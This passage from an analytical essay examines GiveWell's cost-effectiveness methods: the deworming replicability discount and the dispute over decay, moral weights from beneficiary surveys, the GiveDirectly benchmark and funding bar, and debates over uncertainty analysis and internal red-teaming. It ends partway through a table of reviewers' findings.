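Doubling someone's consumption is a gain of 0.69 on the logarithmic scale, so 0.115 is about a sixth of a unit of value. Because a treatment costs only $0.50, this is roughly 0.33 units per dollar, or around 110 times the benchmark. GiveWell's estimate for most of the Nigerian states it has funded is 11 to 15 times the benchmark. The worm burden adjustment probably explains most of the gap. GiveWell names this and the replicability adjustment as its largest deductions, though other corrections and higher local costs may also contribute to the gap.

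### Where the 13% comes from

GiveWell's *Context on deworming replicability adjustment* (2020) explains that the discount is so heavy because there is little high-quality evidence, nobody knows how the effect would come about, and the measured gain is surprisingly large. These reasons are sensible, but they don't establish exactly how large the discount should be.

GiveWell first estimated the effect it would have expected without the Kenyan income results. *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay* (Cohen, 2023) puts this starting guess at about 1%, based on what deworming seems to do for health and on other ways it could raise income. GiveWell then moved the guess toward the trial result by an amount that depended on how uncertain each was. It compared calculations of this kind with an informal judgment of the evidence and settled on 1.4%, which is 13% of the measured effect.

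In an example that Cohen gave in 2022, the starting guess is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and a study finds 10 with a standard deviation of 1. Each number is weighted by one divided by its squared standard deviation, so the guess has a weight of 16 and the study a weight of 1. The new estimate is (16 × 0.5 + 1 × 10) ÷ 17, or 1.06, and GiveWell would keep 11% of the study's effect. If the study had found 5, the estimate would be 0.76, and GiveWell would keep 15%. Halving the measured effect lowers the estimate by only 28% because the starting guess contributes 0.47 in both cases.

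GiveWell's actual estimate of 1.4% is also mostly its starting guess, rather than the trial result with a large safety margin. The Kenyan trial moved the estimate from 1% to 1.4%, about 4% of the distance to the measured effect. In an old post on its cost-effectiveness analyses, GiveWell admitted that the adjustment was "not well-grounded in data". It has since documented its reasoning much more fully, but the starting guess still depends on several subjective choices.

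### Does the gain fade?

In 2022 the Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effect on people's happiness, tried to reproduce GiveWell's deworming model. It noticed that GiveWell assumed a constant income gain for 40 years, although the measured gain had shrunk at each follow-up. The institute's *Deworming and decay* calculated a decline of about 12% a year. That decline would cut the total benefit over a working life by 60% and push nearly all the deworming charities below GiveWell's funding bar, which was then 10 times the benchmark.

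GiveWell had noticed the decline but had never publicly explained why it ignored it. In conversation, GiveWell told the institute that it had strong prior reasons to expect a constant effect and that the 87% discount was already severe. The institute found the second reason puzzling. It argued that GiveWell should correct a specific flaw in the model separately, rather than absorb it into a general discount chosen to make the result look plausible.

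Cohen replied that GiveWell had given the issue too little weight but that 60% was too much. The institute had modeled the decline as starting from the average of the three follow-ups. If the gain shrinks over time, he argued, it must have been above that average at first, and starting from the ten-year result would double the first-year benefit. He also defended adjusting the discount, because a smaller measured effect is less surprising and GiveWell should discount it less. One of the institute's authors later conceded that a different starting value was reasonable and would make the change much smaller.

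In 2023 Cohen published the revised calculation, which applies a separate replicability adjustment to each follow-up.

| Follow-up | Measured effect (log scale) | Share kept | GiveWell's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.234 | 7% | 1.6% |
| 15 years | 0.185 | 8% | 1.5% |
| 20 years | 0.066 | 19% | 1.3% |

Extended over 40 years, these estimates give a total benefit of 0.093 instead of 0.115, a fall of 19%. GiveWell gave only half weight to the possibility that the gain fades, so its final correction was a cut of 10%. It did this because the three estimates are imprecise and the surveys changed between rounds, for instance by adding farm profits at 15 years. A quick review of ten other long-term studies also found no consistent pattern, with the effect on income falling in three, rising in two and mixed in five.

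Cohen was clearly right about the starting value. His defense of the adjustment is also arithmetically sound, but it supports the institute's broader complaint that GiveWell's prior beliefs almost entirely determine its estimate. The measured effect fell by 72% between the first and last follow-ups, while GiveWell's estimate fell by about a fifth. New results, good or bad, can't change an estimate much when the model is this insensitive to its main evidence.

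### How much depends on the discount

The next table shows how GiveWell's estimate for Nigeria changes with the share of the Kenyan effect that GiveWell keeps, with everything else held fixed. It treats the whole benefit as income, which makes up nearly all of the benefit in GiveWell's model.

| Share of the measured effect kept | Effect on income | Multiple of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no replicability adjustment) | 0.109 | 85–115 |
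| 20% | 0.022 | 17–23 |
| 13% (GiveWell's choice) | 0.014 | 11–15 |
| 9% (GiveWell's starting guess alone) | 0.010 | 8–11 |
| 5% | 0.005 | 4–6 |

Deworming in Nigeria clears today's funding bar of 6 after a discount of 90%, but not after one of 95%. Two careful analysts could easily differ by that much, and the Kenyan data could not show which of them was right. The program would still pass if GiveWell ignored the Kenyan income results and used only its starting guess, because deworming costs so little. Hamory and colleagues calculate that it would earn a 10% yearly return if it raised income by just $7.99 a year, a tenth of the earnings gain that they measured and could not distinguish from zero.

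A low price lets a weakly supported program pass, but the conclusion then depends on who chooses the discount. SoGive, another charity evaluator, spent about 200 hours on its review, *Economic losers*, and estimated that deworming is 6 to 10 times as cost-effective as cash. It settled on that range mainly because dewormed workers may get jobs that other people would otherwise have had, which GiveWell's discount was not designed to cover. In *A can of worms*, the Happier Lives Institute found no statistically significant long-term effect on people's wellbeing and declined to recommend deworming.

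### Why deworming left the list of top charities

In August 2022 GiveWell removed all four of its deworming programs from its list of top charities. Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs* reported that GiveWell considered their impact too uncertain for that list, though it still saw "a small chance they may lead to large income gains later in life". An average gain of 1.4% is consistent with this description, since it is roughly the expected gain if there is a 13% chance that the full Kenyan effect is real and an 87% chance that there is no effect.

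The removal did not reflect a lower estimate of deworming's cost-effectiveness. GiveWell told Evidence Action, the nonprofit that runs Deworm the World, that its opinion had not changed, and it continued to fund deworming. In May 2023, Sightsavers (2023) announced $16.9 million for deworming on GiveWell's recommendation, with an estimated cost-effectiveness almost double the funding bar.

Since then GiveWell has begun to withdraw, mainly for other reasons. A $1.4 million grant in May 2025 continued its support in four Nigerian states and paid for a final year in Kenya and in one province of Pakistan. GiveWell (2025) no longer considers deworming a high priority, because the grants take a lot of staff time for their small size and because it is not confident that continued treatment is cost-effective. In its model, GiveWell assumes that infections would be as common without its funding as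 they were before the program began. In Kenya the share of children with intestinal worms fell from 32% in 2012 to 6% in 2021–22, so stopping now would probably leave far fewer children infected than GiveWell assumes, at least at first.

Deworming is the closest GiveWell comes to a speculative bet, but researchers have measured the effect behind it by comparing the incomes of people treated earlier with those of people treated later. Another round of the Kenyan survey is under way. Worm counts can also show when a program has cleared most infections, as they did in Kenya. GiveWell has less evidence in India, where it directed about $10 million to deworming without first paying for surveys of how many children were already getting the pills. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2026) concludes that the program's impact is difficult to measure reliably without those surveys.

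## Moral weights, cash transfers and the funding bar

Bednets mostly prevent deaths, while deworming mostly raises incomes. To fund both from one budget, GiveWell has to decide how large a gain in income is worth one life. It currently values averting a young child's death from malaria as much as doubling the consumption of 116 very poor people for a year. This ratio affects which programs GiveWell funds, yet GiveWell (2025) calls its approach to such weights unsatisfactory and says the approach lacks a clear rationale.

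### How GiveWell values income and health

GiveWell converts a change in a person's yearly consumption into units of value with a logarithm:

units = ln(new consumption ÷ old consumption) ÷ ln 2, or about 1.44 × ln(new ÷ old)

The formula reflects the common assumption that an extra dollar does more good for a poorer person. Someone whose consumption rises from $500 to $1,000 a year gains one unit, and a further $500 adds 0.58 units. For someone living on $50,000 a year, an extra $500 adds about 0.014 units.

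Deaths and illness have no such formula, so GiveWell assigns them weights directly.

| Outcome | Units of value |
|---|---|
| Doubling one person's consumption for a year | 1 |
| Averting a year lived with disability | 2.3 |
| Averting a lifetime of clubfoot | 30 |
| Averting the death of a newborn | 84 |
| Averting a death at age 1–4 | 127 |
| Averting a death at age 5–9 | 134 |
| Averting a death at age 40 | 86 |
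| Averting a death over age 80 | 12 |

The figure of 116 for malaria is an average over the ages at which malaria kills children under five.

A "year lived with disability" means the loss of one full year of healthy life, and each condition counts as a fraction of that. GiveWell values averting one such year at 2.3 units and gives clubfoot in both feet a severity of 0.237, so curing a case for 50 years is worth 0.237 × 50 × 2.3, or about 27 units. GiveWell got the 2.3 by dividing the weight of a death at each age by the average number of years a person of that age has left, then averaging the results. It used only ages ten and up, because its weights for small children are low for the number of years they lose. For example, a newborn who dies loses more years than a five-year-old, but GiveWell gives the newborn's death 50 fewer units.

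### Where the weights come from

Each member of GiveWell's staff used to choose a set of moral weights, and some considered the grief that a death causes or how personhood develops in early life. In early 2019, this method valued preventing a child's death at 48 units and an adult's at 85. GiveWell (2020) later noted the method's drawbacks: the staff were few, they knew little about the lives of the people the programs serve, and the weights could change a lot when employees joined or left.

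In 2019 GiveWell paid the research organization IDinsight to survey people living in poverty. Redfern, Li and colleagues interviewed 1,820 people in Ghana and Kenya (*Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods*, 2024). The interviewers described a new disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people who caught it over ten years, and a medicine that would save 5 of the 20. On average, people said they would pay $393 for the medicine, in installments over the ten years. That is about half of their average annual consumption of $751, or about 5% of their consumption over the ten years. Both dollar figures are adjusted for local prices (purchasing power parity, or PPP).

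This medicine should save one of every 200 people who take it, and together those 200 people would pay about $78,600 for it. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, and it equals about 105 years of one person's consumption. For children under five, the amount parents and caregivers would pay implies a value of $93,000, or 124 years of consumption.

The interviewers also asked people to choose for their whole community between saving one more child and giving cash to more households. On average, respondents valued one child's life as much as 91 transfers of $1,000 (95% confidence interval about 4 to 178). The estimate was 15 transfers in Kenya and 201 in Ghana. About 38% of respondents never chose the cash, even at 10,000 transfers. Redfern and colleagues call the results of the two methods similar, but the $91,100 implied by this method is not adjusted for local prices.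 With that adjustment, it would be roughly twice the figure from the medicine question.

There are good reasons to doubt that the answers measure people's real preferences. About 37% of respondents failed a check on whether they understood small probabilities, and the main estimate excludes them. People who were first offered a medicine twice as effective would pay only about 50% more for it. GiveWell noticed that respondents valued seven- and eight-year-olds far above six- and nine-year-olds, probably because the samples were small. It also put little trust in the many answers that valued a life above $10 million.

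GiveWell still used the survey, because it indicated that the staff had undervalued lives relative to income, and children relative to adults. GiveWell combined the survey with its earlier work and settled on 100 units for a death at any age. The medicine question happens to give nearly the same number, but GiveWell chose 100 by weighing several imperfect sources.

In 2020 GiveWell then surveyed about 70 of its largest donors on whom they would rather save. It based its curve of values by age 60% on their answers, 30% on the years of life lost at each age and 10% on the weights of one employee whose views were near the staff median. It used years of life lost in place of the results by age from a survey in Ghana and Kenya, which were too jagged to use. GiveWell scaled the curve so that the values for a malaria death under five and one over five still averaged 100. New data on the ages at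 which malaria kills have since changed those values to 116 for under five and 73 for over five.

So the 60% share for donors affects how GiveWell compares a newborn with a 40-year-old, but not how it compares a life with income. That ratio dates from 2019. GiveWell paid for a second study in 2025, described in IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*. In Kenya and India, IDinsight tried several techniques to make hypothetical answers more realistic, but they did not make people's preferences more consistent. The Kenyan results were close to those of 2019. About a quarter of respondents again said that no number of cash transfers would outweigh one child's life. The similar results make it less likely that the first answers were a fluke, but they can't show whether people would act on them.

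A physician commenting on GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* raised another problem, parents' grief, which in his experience can last many years. GiveWell replied that it doesn't model grief separately, though survey respondents may have had it in mind.

### How other weights change the ranking

The next table shows the Ugandan bednet program's cost-effectiveness under other moral weights. The calculation uses the shares of benefit in GiveWell's model (59% from preventing deaths under age five, 9% from preventing later deaths and 32% from increasing income) and assumes that the additional benefits change in proportion.

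| Source of the weights | Death under five | Death at five or over | Nets in Uganda, multiple of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell today | 116 | 73 | 15.5 |
| GiveWell's staff, early 2019 | 48 | 85 | 10 |
| Governments and health bodies, as GiveWell estimated in 2017 | 93 | 75 | 14 |
| Willingness to pay in Ghana and Kenya | 124 | 105 | 17 |
| Value of a statistical life, extrapolated from rich countries | about 50 | about 50 | 10 |

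Few researchers have measured the value of a statistical life in very poor countries, so analysts often take figures from rich countries and scale them down for income, as in the last row. Redfern and colleagues found a value more than twice what the preferred version of this method predicts for people as poor as their respondents. An analyst who relied on the method would arrive at a weight close to the one GiveWell's staff once gave a child's death.

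Deworming in Nigeria stays at 11 to 15 times the benchmark in every row because nearly all its value comes from income. Nets in Uganda rank above it under today's weights and below it in the second and fifth rows. Both programs clear a bar of 6 in all five rows, so the choice of weights affects their order much more than whether GiveWell would consider them good enough to fund. GiveWell reached a similar conclusion in 2017, when it found that government estimates often value a year of healthy life at two to three doublings of income, and that such weights would not change its overall view of its top charities.

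The weights matter more for programs that aim mainly to raise incomes, but GiveWell funds few of these. In GiveWell's example, a life-saving program starts at 10 times the benchmark and an income program at 6 times. If GiveWell doubled the value it places on consumption, both would rise to 12. The life-saving program gains too, because healthier children earn more later. GiveWell notes that this example unrealistically holds the value of cash fixed. The benchmark is itself a gain in consumption, so its value would also double. The income program would then stay at 6 and the life-saving program would fall to 6. The two programs tie either way, but someone who saw only the multiples would think that GiveWell had found better programs in the first case and that its best programs had become worse in the second.

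Other evaluators have chosen somewhat different weights. Coefficient Giving puts 25% more weight on health relative to income than GiveWell. Founders Pledge's *Our approach to moral weights* averages three ways of comparing a life with income: the views of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, the preferences of people in extreme poverty, and a calculation based on happiness. GiveWell has tried measuring programs by life satisfaction alone. By that measure, $1,000 spent on nets produced 70 points of satisfaction lasting a year, compared with 17 for StrongMinds, a charity that provides psychotherapy.

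An AI safety model that counts only deaths averted can be compared with nets without any of these weights. The modeler needs them to convert the result into a multiple of the benchmark. Halving the weight of a death then halves the multiple for AI safety but reduces the multiple for nets in Uganda by only a third. The ratio of lives to income therefore affects the comparison between AI safety and nets, as well as the comparison of each with cash.

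### What cash transfers do

Until November 2025, GiveWell's benchmark was a real program, GiveDirectly's cash transfers. GiveDirectly, an American nonprofit, sends about $1,000 by mobile phone to households in poor villages of Kenya, Malawi, Mozambique, Rwanda and Uganda. Each household gets the money once and may spend it on anything. Most recipients report spending some of it on housing and food. Three trials measured spending on temptations such as alcohol and cigarettes, and none found a meaningful increase.

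GiveWell's *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024) reviews five randomized trials comparing recipients with people who got no cash. The table shows how much more recipients spent or consumed in four of them.

| Trial | Time since the transfer | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya, about $700 per household | 9 months | +22% |
| The same trial | 3 years | +9%, not statistically significant |
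| Rwanda, about $500 | 13 months | +30% |
| Kenya, $1,000 to the poorer households in each village | 19 months | +13% |
| The same trial, preliminary result | 5–7 years | +12% |
| Kenya, about $1,000 to every household in a village | 2 years | +6% |

The fifth trial found large early gains in Malawi that faded within two years, and no statistically significant gain in Liberia. GiveWell concludes that consumption jumps in the first year and then declines gradually for about a decade. The 12% result after five to seven years contradicts this, since it implies almost no decline. GiveWell gives it little weight because nobody outside the project has checked it, and because people in Uganda who received about $400 in a different program had no advantage after nine years. If GiveWell accepted the 12% result, its estimate for GiveDirectly would rise from 3–4 times the old benchmark to 4–6 times.

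**Spillovers.** The trial behind the 13% also changed GiveWell's view of how cash affects recipients' neighbors. Egger and colleagues (2022) studied transfers to 10,500 households in western Kenya. A recipient might pay a miller to grind more grain, and the miller might then buy more eggs. If the mill were already busy, the miller could raise prices instead, leaving people who had received nothing worse off. They found that each dollar of transfers produced $2.50 of economic activity, while prices rose by only 0.1%. About 70% of the activity was extra consumption by people who had received no transfer.

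GiveWell's *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers* (2024) calls the study by Egger and colleagues high-quality and reports that its findings held up in a reanalysis GiveWell commissioned. But the findings are imprecise, and at the usual 5% threshold the study could not rule out that a dollar of transfers produced only a dollar of economic activity. Four other studies of GiveDirectly's program found no benefit to neighbors or a slight harm.

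GiveWell therefore keeps 60% of the spillover effect to adjust for internal validity. It then keeps 80% of the remainder for Kenya and 70–75% for the other countries, because it expects smaller spillovers in remote areas and in villages where everybody receives cash. It also assumes that better-off households, such as shop owners, get more of the gain. In GiveWell's model, neighbors get 60–70% as much benefit as recipients, compared with about 180% if the study is taken at face value.

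GiveDirectly objects to the discount for remote areas because newer work by the same researchers predicts larger spillovers there, and because the effect of each dollar should stay about the same as programs grow. GiveWell read that work and found the opposite arguments more convincing, though it calls its own adjustments speculative. A trial under way in Malawi should help settle the question. GiveWell is less skeptical here than with deworming, where it keeps only 13% of another large and imprecise Kenyan result. The difference seems reasonable because the mechanism is clearer for cash. People who receive it spend it at local businesses, whereas nobody has shown how deworming would raise adult incomes.

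The same research team later reported that deaths among children under five fell by about 45% in households that received cash. Harsha Thirumurthy, an economist not involved in the study, called this "easily the biggest impact on child survival that I've seen" from an anti-poverty program, as Common Dreams reported. GiveWell halves the effect because it doesn't understand how cash could save so many children, and because the result implies that these families had a third fewer child deaths than the average Kenyan family, despite being poorer.

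Even the full effect would add little to GiveWell's estimate. At about $1,200 per household including overheads, $1 million reaches about 830 households, which have about 470 children under five. Around 23 of those children would otherwise die, and a 46% reduction, the preliminary figure GiveWell used, would save 10 or 11 of them. That is roughly $100,000 per life saved, about 20 times the cost of saving a life with nets. At 116 units of value per death averted, the effect adds only 0.4 times the benchmark.

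### Why the estimate for cash tripled

In November 2024 GiveWell announced that GiveDirectly's program was three to four times as cost-effective as it had thought, though the program itself had hardly changed. The table adds GiveWell's revisions one at a time and shows the results as multiples of the old estimate.

| Estimate after each revision | Kenya | Rwanda | Malawi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old estimate | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
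| Spillovers to neighbors | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Fewer deaths | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Poorer recipients than assumed | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Gains that fade more slowly | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Other benefits and downsides | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.8 |

In the third revision, GiveWell stopped assuming that recipients everywhere were about as poor as those in Kenya, who consume $652 a year in PPP dollars. It now estimates consumption at $533 in Rwanda and $470 in Malawi. The same cash is a larger proportional gain in those countries, so it counts for more when the value of consumption is logarithmic.

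In Rwanda the average recipient spends $407 of the transfer in the first year, which raises consumption by 76%. By the formula, this is worth 1.44 × ln 1.76, or 0.82 units. Adding later years, multiplying by the 3,323 people whom $1 million reaches, and deducting 10% because richer recipients probably gain more gives about 5,700 units. Spillovers add 3,600 units, averted deaths 840 and other effects 820. The total is about 11,000 units, or 0.011 per dollar. GiveWell puts this at 3.3 times its benchmark, which implies that the unrounded benchmark was nearer 0.0033 than 0.003.

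GiveWell's 50% range for Rwanda runs from 2.0 to 4.1. Spillovers and the persistence of the gains account for much of that width.

### A benchmark that no longer depends on GiveDirectly

If GiveWell had kept defining its benchmark as GiveDirectly's program, the new estimate would have cut every other program's multiple by a factor of three or four. The multiple for nets in Uganda would have dropped from 15.5 to about 5, even though the nets would have saved just as many children. GiveWell instead kept the old value for a year and described it as its pre-2024 estimate of cash transfers in Kenya. A commenter named Jonas suggested a fixed "cash value" that deliberately left out spillovers.

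GiveWell adopted something similar in November 2025. It now defines the benchmark as the value per dollar of doubling the consumption of a person who lives on $2.15 a day in 2017 PPP dollars, the World Bank's poverty line when GiveWell set the benchmark. That is $785 a year, which costs about $330 in ordinary money at the exchange rate in GiveWell's Kenyan model. One unit for $330 is 0.003 units per dollar, the same value as before. GiveWell says it chose this definition partly to keep that value, so that earlier estimates remain comparable.

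The new benchmark counts only the recipients' extra consumption, not spillovers, health gains or lower mortality, while GiveWell counts many side benefits of the programs it compares with the benchmark. A program at 6 times the benchmark is therefore only about twice as cost-effective as GiveDirectly's actual program, and 1.6 times as cost-effective in Malawi. GiveWell has not settled whether health programs also produce spillovers through higher incomes. It expects any such spillovers to be smaller than those from cash, because the income gains arrive slowly and are spread across a population, whereas cash reaches a whole village at once.

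### The funding bar

The funding bar was 10 times the benchmark in 2022 and still near 10 in late 2024, when GiveWell estimated that GiveDirectly's program was 30–40% as cost-effective as GiveWell's own marginal grant. The bar was 8 by the time GiveWell (2025) introduced the new benchmark in November, and it has been 6 since at least May 2026.

To reach 6 times the benchmark, a program must produce 0.018 units per dollar (6 × 0.003). Dividing the weight of a death by 0.018 gives the most GiveWell would pay to avert that death if the program had no other benefit. A young child's death from malaria has a weight of 116, so the most GiveWell would pay to avert it is about $6,400 (116 ÷ 0.018).

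| Death averted | Weight | Most at 10x | Most at 8x | Most at 6x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 84 | $2,800 | $3,500 | $4,700 |
| Under five, from malaria | 116 | $3,900 | $4,800 | $6,400 |
| Age 5–9 | 134 | $4,500 | $5,600 | $7,400 |
| Age 40 | 86 | $2,900 | $3,600 | $4,800 |
| Over 80 | 12 | $400 | $500 | $670 |

These limits would be about a tenth lower with a benchmark of 0.0033. Actual programs can cost more per death averted and still meet the bar, because they have other benefits. The Nigerian nets, at about $7,200 per child's death averted, would fall short of today's bar if only those deaths counted.

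GiveWell moves its bar mainly in response to changes in how much money it expects to have. It tries to set the bar so that it can fund every program it finds above it. When it expects more money, it can fund good programs it would previously have turned down. GiveWell estimates that the cut from 8 to 6 will allow about $90 million of extra grants this year, a small part of an expected total of $1 billion or more. Most of its grants are well above the bar.

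Coefficient Giving sets its own bar for global health and tries to keep it level with GiveWell's. If the two differed, it could do more good by moving money to whichever had the higher bar. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving halved its bar, which it estimates is now equivalent to about 4.5 in GiveWell's units. At that level, the limit on spending to prevent a young child's death from malaria would be $8,600. The conversion between the two organizations' units is uncertain. Coefficient Giving revised it in 2025, which made GiveWell's recommendations look 44% better, mostly because of a new comparison of how the two organizations evaluate grants.

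Because the bar depends on budgets, a claim that an AI safety grant beats it needs a date. A grant at 100 times the benchmark was 10 times the bar in 2024 and is almost 17 times the bar now because the bar has fallen. GiveWell's bar may fall further if Coefficient Giving keeps adding money. It could rise again, since much of the expected funding depends on the value of what Coefficient Giving calls "extremely volatile assets".

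## How GiveWell handles uncertainty and corrects its errors

GiveWell compares its best guess of a program's value per dollar, a single number, with its funding bar. Cohen, who revised the deworming estimate, now leads the team that checks GiveWell's research. In the 2026 public webinar *Looking Back to Give Better*, he said it is easy to turn down a program estimated at 8 when the bar is 10 and forget the "huge error bands" around the 8. Critics have argued since 2022 that GiveWell should calculate those bands and use them in its decisions. GiveWell has mostly preferred to correct the inputs to its models and, since 2025, to review how its grants turned out.

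### Best guesses and the ranges around them

Each input in a GiveWell model is a single number, ideally the average of its possible values, weighted by their probability. To find out which inputs matter most, GiveWell runs one-way sensitivity checks. It sets one input to a low value and then a high value, keeps the others fixed, and records how much the result changes. The low and high values are usually the 25th and 75th percentiles, the ends of the staff's 50% range.

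Several inputs can be wrong at once, so changing one input at a time doesn't show how uncertain the whole estimate is. A Monte Carlo simulation shows this by running the model many times, drawing a new value for each uncertain input every time, and recording the spread of the results. In December 2023, GiveWell said in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it would give percentiles for its key inputs and, for some programs, run simple simulations to get percentiles for the final result. Staff would choose the ranges by judgment, because a trial's confidence interval accounts only for random error, and some inputs, such as the probability that another funder would step in, have no confidence interval.

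GiveWell illustrated the plan with nets in Uganda, which it estimated at 18 times the benchmark, with a 25th percentile of 7 and a 75th of 27. (Its published model gives 15.5.) The funding bar was then about 10 times the benchmark, so GiveWell's estimates implied a more than one-in-four chance that its best-known program was below the bar.

The plan then stalled. A reader looked through GiveWell's grants up to June 2024 and found none that reported the full uncertainty of its estimate. Cohen replied that GiveWell should have added the ranges, but that it had run into problems with the simulations and chosen to publish updated reports without the ranges. In November 2024 GiveWell gave a 50% range for its whole estimate for cash transfers in Rwanda, but the range it gave for the Nigerian nets a month later came from varying malaria mortality alone.

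GiveWell also relies on judgment from outside the model. Its staff ask whether experts they trust believe in a program and whether the charity has done similar work well. In the webinar, the program director Julie Faller described a vaccination program that looked promising because a statistical model estimated many deaths from preventable diseases. Good recent evidence showed that most children in the area were already getting their vaccines, so GiveWell concluded that the estimate was probably too high. This contributed to its decision not to fund the program.

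Staff also check the models against their intuition. If one program comes out at 20 times the benchmark and another at 10, and staff don't believe the difference, they look for the inputs responsible and change any they can't defend. This catches mistakes, but it also pulls the results toward what staff already expected.

### The case for simulating everything

In 2022 GiveWell held the Change Our Mind contest, which paid outsiders to criticize its cost-effectiveness analyses. GiveWell received 49 entries with about 100 separate suggestions, and in December it announced awards totaling nearly $120,000. Noah Haber's entry, *GiveWell's Uncertainty Problem*, shared first place.

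Haber argued that a funder who picks the programs with the highest estimates tends to pick those whose estimates are too high by luck (the optimizer's curse), and that the most uncertain programs benefit most from this luck. Choosing programs this way saves fewer lives, even if the funder doesn't mind taking risks. Haber proposed simulating the models and ranking programs by a low point in the results, such as the 20th percentile. A program with a best guess of 10 and a 20th percentile of 8 would then rank above one with a best guess of 12 and a 20th percentile of 4.

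Sam Nolan, Hannah Rokebrand and Tanae Rao won an honorable mention for putting a probability distribution on every input in GiveWell's model. Their averages barely differed from GiveWell's best guesses. Rao's follow-up, *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*, assumed that a typical charity produces about 0.01 units of value per dollar, roughly three times the benchmark. It moved each estimate toward that figure, with the most uncertain estimates moving furthest. This lowered New Incentives, which pays parents in Nigeria small sums to have their children vaccinated, from second to fourth among GiveWell's top charities.

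The result depended on how much of the uncertainty Rao included. With an eighth of it, the ranking stayed the same. With a quarter, New Incentives came third, and with half or more it came fourth. To see why, suppose an invented charity A has an estimate of 10 with a standard deviation of 3, and an invented charity B has an estimate of 9 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The typical charity's value is 3, also with a standard deviation of 1.5. Averaging each estimate with the typical value, weighted by precision, gives 4.4 for A and 6 for B. If the analyst captures only an eighth of each charity's uncertainty, the results are 9.6 for A and 8.9 for B, so A ranks first. Rao concluded that a partial simulation could be misleading because it might omit the uncertainties that should change the ranking.

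Rao called the calculation rough and has since added a note saying the post no longer fully reflects the author's views. The post also doesn't address the obvious objection that the choice of distributions is arbitrary.

Froolow, who builds cost-effectiveness models for a large pharmaceutical company, made a broader case in the essay *Methods for improving uncertainty analysis in EA cost-effectiveness models*. Health economists routinely use several tools that GiveWell did not. One is threshold analysis, which asks how far an input would have to move before it changed a decision. Froolow believed that GiveWell had left indirect malaria deaths out of its estimate for nets, and calculated that nets would overtake the leading charity only if malaria caused more than 1.44 indirect deaths for each direct one. GiveWell's experts put the maximum at about 1, so the supposed error could not have changed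 which charity came first. (GiveWell later said that contest entrants who thought it had ignored indirect deaths had misread a confusing calculation.)

Another tool estimates the value of settling a question. GiveWell had cut its estimate for Helen Keller Intl, which supplies vitamin A, to 66% of its original value to allow for problems at the charity, such as treating the same child twice. Froolow found that Helen Keller would overtake the leading charity if the correct figure were above 92%, gave this a 12% chance, and valued discovering it at about $35 million. A study that settled the question would therefore be worth up to about $4 million. This assumes that GiveWell would move all its money to Helen Keller if the figure proved to be above 92%, which Froolow admits is unrealistic.

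Froolow also ran GiveWell's 2022 model 500 times, varying all the inputs. The deworming charity Sightsavers came first in about a third of the runs, Helen Keller in another third, and the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) or one of two other deworming programs in the rest. These shares are weak evidence about the charities, because Froolow guessed most of the ranges, often setting them at 5, 20 or 50 percent either side of GiveWell's figure. Froolow warns repeatedly that an analyst can partly determine a simulation's result by choosing the ranges.

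### GiveWell's reply

GiveWell's main objection to Haber's rule is that it would count the same doubt twice. The deworming model already keeps only 13% of the income gain measured in Kenya, because GiveWell doubts the result. Judging the program by its 20th percentile would discount it again for the same reason. GiveWell could avoid this by removing its adjustments, simulating the raw data and discounting the final result once. It accepts that this would work in principle, but its staff find it easier to judge whether a 10% rise in income is plausible than whether a final multiple is. A simulation also can't reveal benefits or harms that are missing from the model.

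The reply depends on GiveWell questioning its inputs, and GiveWell found cases where it had not. To measure insecticide resistance, it averaged all the mosquito tests from each country, although results within a country often ranged from 0% to 100%. It therefore lowered its estimate of the effect of nets by 59% in Chad and 14% in neighboring Nigeria, a difference that was probably mostly noise and may have steered money away from Chad. In another model, GiveWell estimated that the rotavirus vaccine could prevent 2% of child deaths from diarrhea in the Indian state of Bihar and 36% in a Nigerian state. Yet a trial in India had found that the vaccine cut severe stomach infections by 54%.

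GiveWell concedes that it can't prove its approach is more accurate, because it rarely learns the true value of an input. But the history of one program, chlorine dispensers at village water points in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi, allows a partial test. The other first-place entry, by Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present, questioned how GiveWell estimated the effect of clean water on child deaths. *GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest and water quality interventions*, a blog post by a researcher who worked on a meta-analysis of water trials, compares the two methods for dispensers in Kenya.

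Trials that counted deaths implied a 6.1% fall in child mortality. GiveWell thought this was implausibly large given what trials had found about diarrhea, so it capped the effect at 5.6%. Romer and Romer Present instead estimated the effect at about 8% from deaths and 3.5% from diarrhea, then averaged the two, weighted by precision, to get 4.6%. This gave the indirect evidence from diarrhea three quarters of the weight, which the blog's author found hard to justify. The more formal method could therefore lower GiveWell's figure by 18% or raise it by 43%, depending on a judgment about whether to include the diarrhea estimate or use the deaths estimate alone.

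A different input contained a much larger error. GiveWell had assumed that about half of the intended users would use the dispensers, but surveys later found that only about a sixth did, which cut the estimated benefit by two thirds. A simulation would have revealed this risk only if someone had given the usage figure a range wide enough to include a sixth. GiveWell is right that better inputs protect a funder more than heavier simulation does, but in this case new data corrected the input after GiveWell's own skepticism had failed to.

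A commenter on the contest results reached a similar conclusion about simulation, using the example of text-message reminders for vaccination. Suppose a reminder is worth $2 and costs between $0.10 and $1. Dividing $2 by the average of those two costs gives $3.60 of value per dollar. Calculating the value per dollar at each cost and averaging the results gives $11. A simulation that allows costs down to a tenth of a cent gives almost $14. The commenter trusted none of these estimates and thought the sensible response was to find out what a reminder costs.

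### What the internal critics found

Between August and November 2023, GiveWell had a team of about five researchers look for flaws in the case for each of its four top charities, which had by then received over $1 billion on its recommendation. The team, most of whom had little experience with the programs, spent two weeks on each. One to four outside experts also reviewed each program. GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024) reports no error large enough to undermine the recommendations, but it lists many smaller ones. The table shows those for which GiveWell estimated an effect on cost-effectiveness.

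| GiveWell's assumption | What the reviewers found | Effect if they are right |
|---|---|---|
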